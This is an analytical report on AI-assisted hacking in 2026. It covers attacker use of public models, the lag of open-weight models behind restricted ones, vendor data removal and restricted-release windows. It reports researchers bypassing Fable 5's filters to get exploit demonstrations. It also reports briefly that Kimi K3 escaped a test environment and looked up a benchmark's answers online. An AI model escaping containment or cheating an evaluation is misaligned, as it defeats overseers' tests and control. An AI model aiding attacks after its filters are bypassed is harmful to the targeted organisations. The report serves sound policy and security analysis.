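Studies of hacking contests suggest that the operator's skill matters more than RAND's figures indicate. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports that experts in the contest it studied gave the AI more technical detail and got better results, while novices wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failed tasks. In another contest, the company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (IT Brief New Zealand, 2026) reports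 that experienced teams gained considerably and less-skilled teams did worse. The teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed in other ways. RAND's finding that novices gained more is also tentative, so the evidence doesn't settle which group benefits most.

None of these studies compares people using one model with people using its immediate successor. RAND's trial included both o3 and GPT-5, but its main results compare AI with no AI. Such a trial would also need to be very large if the two models were released close together. On AISI's 4.7-month trend and the same illustrative slope as before, a model released two months later would raise the success rate on a middling task from 50% to about 56%. If people's results improved by the same amount, the formula gives about 1,080 participants per group. A seven-month gap would raise the rate to about 71%,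 and 81 participants per group would be enough. A trial of RAND's size could therefore measure a step like the one from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra only if people's results improved as much as the models' own scores.

### The models attackers used

The table lists documented cases up to December 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses the first five. Google announced the sixth, according to Insurance Journal, and the last comes from Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026).

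| Case | Attacker | AI used | What the AI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025 | Probably a Chinese state-sponsored group | Claude Code | Most of the tasks, from scouting targets to stealing data |
| Breach of nine Mexican government agencies, 2025–2026 | One capable operator | Claude Code and ChatGPT | Scouted hundreds of servers and sped up work on exploits |
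| Fake remote IT workers | Jasper Sleet, a North Korean group | ChatGPT, Gemini and others | Helped with false identities, job interviews and coding |
| Phishing | Black Basta, a ransomware group | ChatGPT | Drafted messages to victims |
| LAMEHUG malware | APT28, a Russian group | Not named | Scouted systems and collected information |
| Zero-day for a planned mass attack, announced 11 May 2026 | A major cybercrime group | Not named | Found the flaw |
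| European Commission, October 2026 | Not named | Artex, a framework for hacking agents; model not named | Reportedly behind the compromise |

Every AI product named in the table was open to the public. The espionage campaign became public five months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the Mexican breach had also begun before that announcement, so attackers did not need the restricted models to carry out serious attacks.

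It is harder to show that the attackers used older models. None of these accounts gives a version number, and someone using Claude Code in 2025 could have had Anthropic's latest model. The autumn 2026 attacks are better evidence. The NCSC reported that attackers targeting organisations in several sectors had combined agent frameworks built for security testing with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Cheap open models are unlikely to be the most capable ones. But resellers also sell access to closed models, possibly including recent ones, and the NCSC doesn't say how many attacks used each.

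The record is also incomplete in ways that could mislead. Developers can detect misuse only on their own services, so known cases probably underrepresent open models. No attack with a restricted Mythos model has been documented, but this could be because attackers had no need for one or because Anthropic succeeded in keeping it from them.

The amount of work left to people varied greatly. In the espionage campaign, the agent reportedly carried out most of the operation. In the Mexican breach, the operator directed every stage, and Claude Code's initial refusals delayed the intrusion by only 40 minutes. CSIS considers the Mexican case more representative. The security company CrowdStrike judged that even APT28, which built AI into its malware, gained no meaningful effectiveness or sophistication from it.

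### Is hacking ability the bottleneck?

The sceptics accept that the models have improved but doubt that most attackers were limited by ability. Lewis argues that Russia, China, the US, the UK, Israel and a few others have probably had abilities like those of Mythos for years, at greater cost. Advanced criminal groups already succeed often enough that, in this view, AI mainly saves them money. Lewis expects poorer countries and less capable criminals to gain most.

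CSIS, citing CrowdStrike, instead expects moderately resourced groups, such as the ransomware gang Akira, to benefit most. These groups have the skill to check a model's output but have lacked the staff to work at scale, whereas less-skilled operators often miss the model's mistakes. The contest results fit this view better. But RAND's second study suggests that the skill requirement is falling, at least for textbook attacks, so Lewis's prediction may become the more accurate one as agents improve.

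Attackers' motives also limit harm. Lewis points out that major powers avoid attacks that could escalate into a wider conflict, and a better model doesn't change that. In a war, that restraint would disappear, and AI would allow faster and more extensive attacks. A state might also use newly found flaws to hide malicious code for later, and the harm would not be visible for some time. So the lack of a surge in state attacks during 2026 is only weak evidence that the new models made no difference to states.

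Many intrusions don't require an exploit. CSIS reports that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and that weaknesses in identity controls, such as stolen or leaked logins, played a material role in almost 90% of Palo Alto Networks' investigations. The largest measured gains from one model to the next have been in exploit development, but an attacker with a valid password may not need an exploit. This is probably the best reason to expect harm to grow more slowly than scores. But attackers may rely on stolen logins partly because exploits have been expensive, and they could change methods as exploits become cheaper.

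Security practitioners quoted in a Reuters story carried by Insurance Journal made a different argument. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, called Mythos Preview "a real technical advance" but thought the alarm went beyond what anyone knew about its practical effect. Anthony Grieco of Cisco compared it to a Formula One car, saying that someone who had only ridden a bike might drive one in a straight line but could not get the most out of it. Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, pointed out that most threats still didn't involve AI and that ransomware attacks already took less than an hour.

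One researcher with early access said the hard part is checking, prioritising and fixing flaws without breaking systems. That is a good reason to doubt that a better model quickly makes software safer, but not a reason to expect less harm, because an attacker needs only one usable flaw and doesn't have to repair anything. If flaws are found faster but not fixed faster, known flaws stay open for longer. Dave Chismon, an official at the NCSC, said in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so AI-assisted attacks are likely to grow as automated defence struggles to keep pace.

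According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, the advantage will probably be temporary. The reasoning is that once both sides have similar tools for finding flaws, the contest will depend on work that AI hasn't taken over, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and using insiders. An operator's skill would then become more valuable again, but only after a period in which some organisations are exposed before they can respond.

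### The NCSC's warnings

On 3 November 2026, the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had seen a surge in discovered flaws but no matching increase in exploitation. Three weeks later, the agency described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

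The two statements are compatible because attackers who switch to AI tools raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without necessarily raising the total. CrowdStrike's count, which CSIS quotes, shows 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, but part of that increase could likewise come from established groups adopting AI.

The NCSC largely agrees with the sceptics about the methods. Martin reports that none of the weaknesses in the autumn attacks were new, that the tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, and that basic good practice would have prevented nearly all of it. The NCSC also considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review. But it gives much more weight than the sceptics do to speed, scale and persistence. An exposed key that might once have gone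 unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. In the formula above, the number of attempts goes up even if m stays the same. Similarly, in an earlier assessment looking ahead to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would give more state and non-state actors the means to break into systems.

The NCSC's warning of 1 December about a "major step change" goes further, because it concerns what the newest models can do. It followed the success of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a range without human defenders. According to KBY Technologies, the agency now thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those that don't meet official security standards such as Cyber Essentials. It advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to install fixes on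 internet-facing systems within hours. But it cautions that the Zero Energy result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

The December warning is a forecast based on a test, while the November report describes attacks that had already happened. The forecast has some support because during 2026 models under test from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real outside systems, which shows that their abilities carry beyond simulations. It is most convincing for weakly defended networks, where the model needs the least help and attackers have the most targets. There is much less evidence for well-defended networks.

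Detection could matter most to whether the forecast proves right. The agent frameworks behind the autumn attacks are noisy and easy to spot, and the NCSC expects that attacks by the newest models would probably be detectable too. But detection helps only if someone responds in time. Irregular found no improvement in evasion between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, though the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be built for stealth. If those frameworks work, a modest gain in evasion could do more harm than another large gain in exploit development.

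## How soon do freely downloadable models catch up with restricted ones?

In AISI's tests, the best open-weight models of 2026 were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The newest example is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October. It attacked simulated networks about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model from June. There is much less evidence about exploit development, where restricted models have had their largest lead.

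### Counting the months

To measure the lag, a tester looks for the earliest closed model that scored about as well as the open one and subtracts the release dates:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the earliest closed model with a similar score

Estimates of the lag are coarse because closed models come out at intervals. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were about three months apart, so if an open model scores between them, its estimated lag changes by about three months depending on which one the tester considers closer. If the open model scores below every closed model in the comparison, the method gives only a minimum lag.

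The lag also depends on the test. The table gives results for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI ran the narrow tasks and The Last Ones, and CAISI produced the two combined scores.

| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 70 narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
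| Hacking tests combined | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| All subjects combined | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |

Tests by two companies found almost no lag. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 performed on par with leading US models in Semgrep's test of finding flaws and Graphistry's test of investigating attacks. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the scores. Semgrep tested for only one kind of flaw, in which a website returns a record without checking that the user is allowed to see it. On a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, and two set-ups of Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's own purpose-built system scored 53% to 61%, so the tools may have mattered more than the model. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved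 28 of 59 challenges, while Claude Opus with Graphistry's tools solved 35.

Both tests measure work that defenders do. Models have differed less at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and a test on which most models get similar scores will make any lag look short.

### From 6–10 months to 4–7

AISI's July study covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open models it considered most likely to be the best at hacking when they were released. On the narrow tasks, with AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four difficulty levels, although only eight of the 70 tasks were at expert level. The open models still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the limit to 50 million tokens and used all 96 tasks, so the lower limit does not explain the similar scores.

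On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped making progress. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI also treats its range results as weaker evidence than its results on narrow tasks, because it has only a few ranges.

DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older, on the narrow tasks. On the cyber range The Last Ones, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the strongest hacking models even when new. V4-Pro therefore lagged by more than seven months there, and the 4-to-7-month figure describes the best open model better than open models in general.

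In internal tests, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, are consistent with that. The model scored 40% on Cybench and 50.5% on CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws in web applications. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, scored 46.9% and 66.7%, so Kimi K2 Thinking lagged by more than five months.

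Open models can fall further behind in ability even as their lag in months shrinks, if the best models are improving faster than before. The middles of AISI's two ranges for the lag are 8 months and 5.5 months. If the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, shortening the lag that much reduces the closed models' advantage in task length from a factor of about 3.3 to about 2.3. But if the pace has since risen to a doubling every 2.9 months, the rough guess for larger token budgets, a 5.5-month lag gives closed models an advantage of a factor of 3.7, slightly more than they had at 8 months.

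### What the open models cost

Open models were much cheaper to run than the older closed models they matched:

| AISI's costs | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per narrow task | $6.12 | $15.17 | $0.28 | $12.50 |
| Per range run of 100 million tokens | $46 | $85 | $1.19 | $85 |

The costs per task cover only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, which excludes the hardest ones. They are also based on the developers' list prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers.

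One cyber range run with Opus 4.5 costs about as much as 71 runs with V4-Pro, but the extra runs would help an attacker only where V4-Pro sometimes succeeds.

### Kimi K3 in July

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 within a week of its release in July 2026. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the exact ExploitBench scores.

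| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model ran arbitrary code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average steps out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The two institutes published no lag in months for Kimi K3, but earlier results on one range, The Last Ones, allow rough estimates. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps with the same token limit, which suggests a lag of about five months. Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Mythos Preview, the first closed model to complete it, had come out three months earlier, which suggests a three-month lag when measured by completions. An early checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, but ten attempts are too few to show whether the two models' success rates differ.

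In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 scored lower despite being released almost three months later, so its lag in exploit development is at least that long.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a scenario in CyScenarioBench, which tests longer attacks. GLM-5.2 had completed none. Every publicly evaluated model scored zero on that test at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve scenarios in early 2026, so open models reached the same threshold about half a year later at most. On FrontierCyber, which uses real products, Kimi K3 solved nothing, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, released the same month, solved 19 of 197 challenges in its own evaluation. Irregular thinks open models now lack reliability over long attacks more than basic hacking knowledge.

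### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open-weight model had reached the level of Mythos 5 for the first time. The comparison used three of AISI's newer ranges. In Doing Life, which has only basic defences, the model starts inside the network. In Doing Life Advanced, it starts outside with no login details and has only a deliberately vulnerable website to attack. The third is Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, gives the results:

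| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | Completed 3 of 10, average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | Completed 1 of 10 | Never completed, best attempt step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | Completed 0 of 12 | Completed 0 of 12 |

AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026) gives the same completions for Doing Life. Both models used the same tools and had no internet connection. The lack of internet access matters because Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment that summer and looked up a benchmark's answers online. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards. It used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot sells it, and the model refused none of the tasks.

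Zero Energy adds little evidence that the two models are equal, because a much weaker model would also have scored zero. The case therefore depends on the two Doing Life ranges, where ten attempts are too few to estimate success rates precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and two in ten with about 3% to 56%.

Each successful run with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, the expected cost per success is about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on Doing Life Advanced. Failed runs may well cost more, since they can continue up to the limit of 200 million tokens.

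Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the weights by 4 November. The lag was therefore about 4.5 months to the release and, if Moonshot met its deadline, about 4.9 months to the weights. Moonshot kept control of the model until it published the weights.

Both figures depend on Mythos 5 being the earliest closed model at this level, which is doubtful. In June, AISI found Mythos Preview about as good as an early checkpoint of Mythos 5, and both got as far as step 21 of Doing Life. If Mythos Preview would also have matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, the lag should be measured from 7 April, which makes it 6.5 months to Kimi K3.1 Pro's release and 6.9 months to the release of its weights.

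Few people could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. Kimi K3, on which it is based, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so the files take up more than a terabyte even when compressed. Most users would rent hardware or buy access from Moonshot, which charges half as much per token as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

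### The data Moonshot removed

Moonshot says it deliberately made Kimi K3.1 Pro worse at hacking. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) quotes the company's aim of not releasing open weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at exploiting flaws as its later training grew. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from its successes and failures. It removed both and kept the general coding work.

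To measure the effect, Moonshot used its own test of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections on. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to run arbitrary code. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives scores for Kimi K3 and a rival open model:

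| Model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's exploit test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data roughly halved the odds of success. But training since Kimi K3 had multiplied those odds by 19, so the released model still has 8.5 times Kimi K3's odds. At the rate Moonshot was improving between July and October, the removal set the model back by a little under a month. An attacker could recover much of the loss by retrying. If attempts were independent and the tasks equally hard, a fourth attempt would raise the released model's score to about 89%.

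The DeepSeek score makes the removal look slightly more useful, because the unfiltered model would have been the best open-weight model at developing exploits on this test and the released one is not.

Moonshot hasn't published the test, so nobody outside the company can check these scores. Maier is most concerned about Moonshot's claim that the model still trails closed models that had been public for at least three months, because that claim also depends on the internal test. Outside evidence suggests that the model improved greatly despite the removal. Franzen reports that Kimi K3 scored 41% and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64% on a hacking index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

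AISI's December result partly contradicts Moonshot. Mythos 5 has the same weights as Claude Fable 5, which had been on sale to the public, with filters, for more than four months when Kimi K3.1 Pro came out. The Kimi model was level with it on the Doing Life ranges. Moonshot's stated aim still holds, because GPT-6 Astra had already shown greater ability by solving Zero Energy. AISI didn't test exploit development, where the removal should matter most, and nobody has reported how the unfiltered version performs on a range.

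### Will the lag hold?

In July, AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its figures whether open models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Kimi K3.1 Pro has now repeated them in attacking networks, and AISI concludes that the gap between open and restricted models "has broadly held".

Open developers have recently improved their models without training new base models, which suggests that they can keep up. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2, and Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes it as close to US models. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that it used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training", the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. Moonshot improved Kimi K3 in the same way. Such gains may shrink as a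 developer gets more out of the same base.

Open developers may also have learned from closed models, which would make the lag depend on what those models are allowed to produce. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder suggests this could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but poorly on hacking, since it may have learned mostly from Claude's answers on other subjects. Fable's filters block most exploit development, so they would have kept that material from anyone copying its outputs. The allegation remains unproven, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's rapid improvement suggests that a developer can build hacking ability in other ways.

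Open developers have also begun to delay releases slightly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety testing with selected security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In October, China proposed export controls on tools for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, AsiaOne reports. A two-week delay hardly changes a lag of several months, but export controls could lengthen it considerably if the final rules cover the weights of general-purpose models.

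The strongest reason to expect a longer lag is the size of the latest improvement in closed models. Kimi K3.1 Pro failed Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, while GPT-6 Astra, released seven weeks earlier, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model should match GPT-6 Astra between early January and early April 2027, and GPT-6.2 Astra between mid-March and mid-June. AISI expects open models to reach today's closed frontier sometime in 2027. If no open-weight model can solve Zero Energy by early April, the lag on that range will have grown beyond seven months.

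## Does restricting only the newest model reduce the risk?

Restricting only the newest model reduces risk for a limited time, and mainly for software whose makers patch quickly. After Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to selected organisations in June 2026, defenders on an ordinary patching schedule had about 11 weeks to find flaws and still get them fixed before a comparable model without filters arrived. That estimate assumes the filters on rival closed models held. If they failed, defenders could have had only four weeks, or none.

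### Who got access in 2026

| Restriction | Who got access | What everyone else could use | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, with Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations at first, about 150 by June | Claude Opus models | 63 days, until Claude Fable 5 came out with filters |
| Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners, later more security teams | Fable 5, which passed cyber requests to Opus 4.8 | From 9 June, with an interruption |
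| GPT-5.6 preview | About 20 partners | Earlier GPT models | 26 June to 9 July |
| GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber abilities | A small group of testers, later approved organisations | Astra with filters | From 3 September |

Project Glasswing began with companies that build or maintain widely used software. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) reports that about 150 organisations had received Mythos Preview by June. In August, Anthropic added Mythos 5 to its code-scanning service and announced a $35 million fund for open-source security. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) notes that a person must review the service's results. TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists three ways to get the November model: a verification programme for security work, another for life sciences, and the scanning service. A company that does only general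 software work cannot use any of them.

OpenAI gave far more people access, but to less powerful models. It started Trusted Access for Cyber in February, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations*, and opened it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams in April, TestingCatalog reports. OpenAI started a second programme, Daybreak, in May and added two levels of access in August. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work such as reviewing code and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks and advanced vulnerability research. The first testers of Astra's full cyber abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name those organisations to Fortune (2026).

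The limits are loosest on older and weaker models. Under OpenAI's current rules, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, which requires Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber, the specialised security model, requires a separate approval on top of that.

Two White House offices, one for cyber policy and one for science policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company began with a limited preview at the government's request, for partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) adds that the government had to approve each of about 20 partners. CAISI then tested the model, and the administration lifted the limits on 8 July,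 according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day.

The GPT-5.6 preview lasted 13 days. Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix the serious flaws that Mythos Preview found, so the delay gave the government time to test GPT-5.6 but left defenders hardly any time to patch.

### Did defenders use the time?

Anthropic argued in May that several companies would soon have models like Mythos Preview and that nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to release one safely. Until then, the maintainers of the most important software could find and fix flaws before attackers had the same tools. Epoch AI's researchers accept the main premise and think there would probably be many more successful attacks if these abilities became widely available, unless defenders patched much faster.

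The argument is strongest for exploit development, where the gap between models is largest. Attackers can study a published fix to locate the flaw and then exploit it. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the US AI policy think tank IAPS, cites data showing that the average time from disclosure to confirmed exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These averages cover only flaws for which an exploit appeared, but they show that attackers were already fast without Mythos. Withholding a model that is better at developing exploits therefore mostly protects harder targets, such as browsers, where older public models usually fail.

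Glasswing's partners used their head start to find more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Oracle, for example, found and fixed flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic didn't say how many of the ten thousand the partners had fixed.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May, maintainers had fixed 75 (14%) of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported. The two-week average counts only flaws that already had a fix, so it understates how long a typical flaw takes to fix.

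According to Anthropic's public dashboard, the company had reported 5,087 flaws of all severities by 2 November and knew of fixes for 12% of them, up from 6% in May. But the number of reported flaws with no known fix rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460, because over the 164 days between the two counts Anthropic sent about 21 reports a day and maintainers fixed about three flaws a day.

Some of those reports do not describe real flaws. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports straight to maintainers without an outside check. Even if all of those were false alarms, and all 629 known fixes were for the other 1,862 reports, only about a third of the checked flaws would have a fix. The number of fixes is also uncertain. Around the end of August, Garrity found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger, while the company's dashboard showed 421.

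By November, outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of these to the maintainers who could fix them. Anthropic blames limited capacity, though someone else may have already reported some of the rest. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them, so other people were finding some of the same problems.

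Slow patching makes a restriction less effective but not worthless. At the pace since May, each extra week of delay allowed maintainers to fix about 23 more of the flaws Anthropic had reported. But clearing the existing backlog at that pace would take nearly four years, and no developer can keep a lead that long.

### Four objections

**Rivals catch up within weeks or months.** Critics such as Schneier pointed to GPT-5.5, which came out in the same month as Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI replied that GPT-5.5 trailed Mythos Preview in exploit development. By late June, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while writing about a third as much text. However, in OpenAI's tests it found flaws in Chromium and Firefox without building a complete working attack on either. Anthropic had predicted that rivals would catch up, and gave that as the reason to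 start patching early. The objection that rivals catch up is therefore mainly about how long the head start lasts, and it is much weaker if the rivals' filters work.

Schneier also rejects the claim that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and the public evidence doesn't settle the question. If he is right, restricting Mythos withholds little from attackers who only need to find flaws, but it still withholds the ability to exploit the difficult ones.

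**Older models are good enough for many attacks.** On 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government banned foreign nationals from using either model. It had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's filters and got it to identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the older Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

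Removing Fable 5 for 19 days therefore withheld none of the capabilities that the report had demonstrated. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it named the models, so others can easily check the claim. The episode doesn't show that restricting Mythos 5 is pointless, because the Amazon researchers never got Fable 5 to do the work that Mythos 5 is unusually good at.

James Lewis, writing for CEPA, makes a broader version of the objection. He doubts that anyone can secure networks by patching when so many flaws already exist, and would rather disrupt criminal groups and punish the states behind attacks. He also suspects that some of the alarm over Mythos is publicity meant to shape regulation in Anthropic's favour. The blogger foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, thinks that is unlikely, because a company in fierce competition gives up a lot of money by not selling an expensive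 model. By Lewis's own analysis, restrictions could still help somewhat, because the poorer countries and less capable criminals he expects to gain most are also the least able to build a substitute.

**Open-weight models follow within months.** Forecasts differed on how soon other models would catch up. In April, foxphilip expected open-weight models to take one to two years to match Mythos Preview. IAPS expected Chinese models to reach that level by November 2026 or sooner. IAPS was closer, at least for attacks on simulated networks, where Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. IAPS concludes that defenders have to move faster, but it doesn't argue for giving up on restrictions.

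**Restrictions also shut out defenders.** IAPS points out that Glasswing's known members mostly made office and internet software. Glasswing seemed to leave out Siemens, Rockwell and Schneider Electric, which make equipment that runs power grids and factories. According to foxphilip, no company or government in Europe or any other middle power was a known member in April. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders outside the special programmes met frequent refusals from the leading models.

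OpenAI partly shares this concern. It said the government's approval process for GPT-5.6 kept the best tools from people who needed them, including defenders, and shouldn't become the long-term default. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), it called for giving trusted defenders everywhere frontier models before attackers use AI on a large scale. Three weeks later it announced strict limits on Astra, so it accepts some restriction but objects to who decides and how many defenders get access.

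Anthropic has responded by widening access in stages and offering other defenders its public models and tools. These help with finding flaws, where the public models are nearly as good, but help less with proving that a flaw is serious, which requires exploit development. The June suspension also showed that foreign defenders who rely on a restricted model can lose access overnight because of a government order. Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations by the end of June, while many partners abroad were still waiting.

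### How long was the protected window?

The value of a restriction depends on how much time defenders have left after allowing for patching:

protected window = time until the first comparable model without equivalent limits − time to fix a flaw and install the fix

If the window is 50 days, a flaw that defenders find within 50 days of the restricted release will be fixed on users' machines before attackers get a comparable model. If the window is negative, attackers will get that model before even a flaw found on the first day is fixed on those machines.

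A rival model with filters doesn't end the window until the filters fail. The first term is therefore the smallest value, across all comparable models, of:

days from the restricted release to the rival's release + days the rival's filters hold

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5, which has the same weights, came out the same day. GPT-5.6 Sol came out 30 days after Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra 86 days after it, both with filters. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, 136 days after Mythos 5, and refused none of AISI's tasks, so its second term is zero.

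Published figures suggest three patching schedules:

- **Fast, 14 days:** the maker needs the two weeks that Anthropic reported, and users get the fix automatically almost at once, as with a browser.
- **Ordinary, 59 days:** the fix takes two weeks, and users have the further 45 days that the industry's disclosure convention usually allows them.
- **Slow, 180 days:** the fix takes the full 90 days allowed before publication, and users install it 90 days later. In a survey of 150 operators of industrial equipment cited by IAPS, only 15% installed patches monthly or more often, and most sectors did so quarterly or less.

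The last three columns give the protected window in days.

| Whose filters fail on launch day | First comparable model without working limits | Fast | Ordinary | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Kimi K3.1 Pro, day 136 | 122 | 77 | −44 |
| OpenAI's, on GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, day 86 | 72 | 27 | −94 |
| OpenAI's, on GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, day 30 | 16 | −29 | −150 |
| Anthropic's, on Fable 5 | Fable 5, day 0 | −14 | −59 | −180 |

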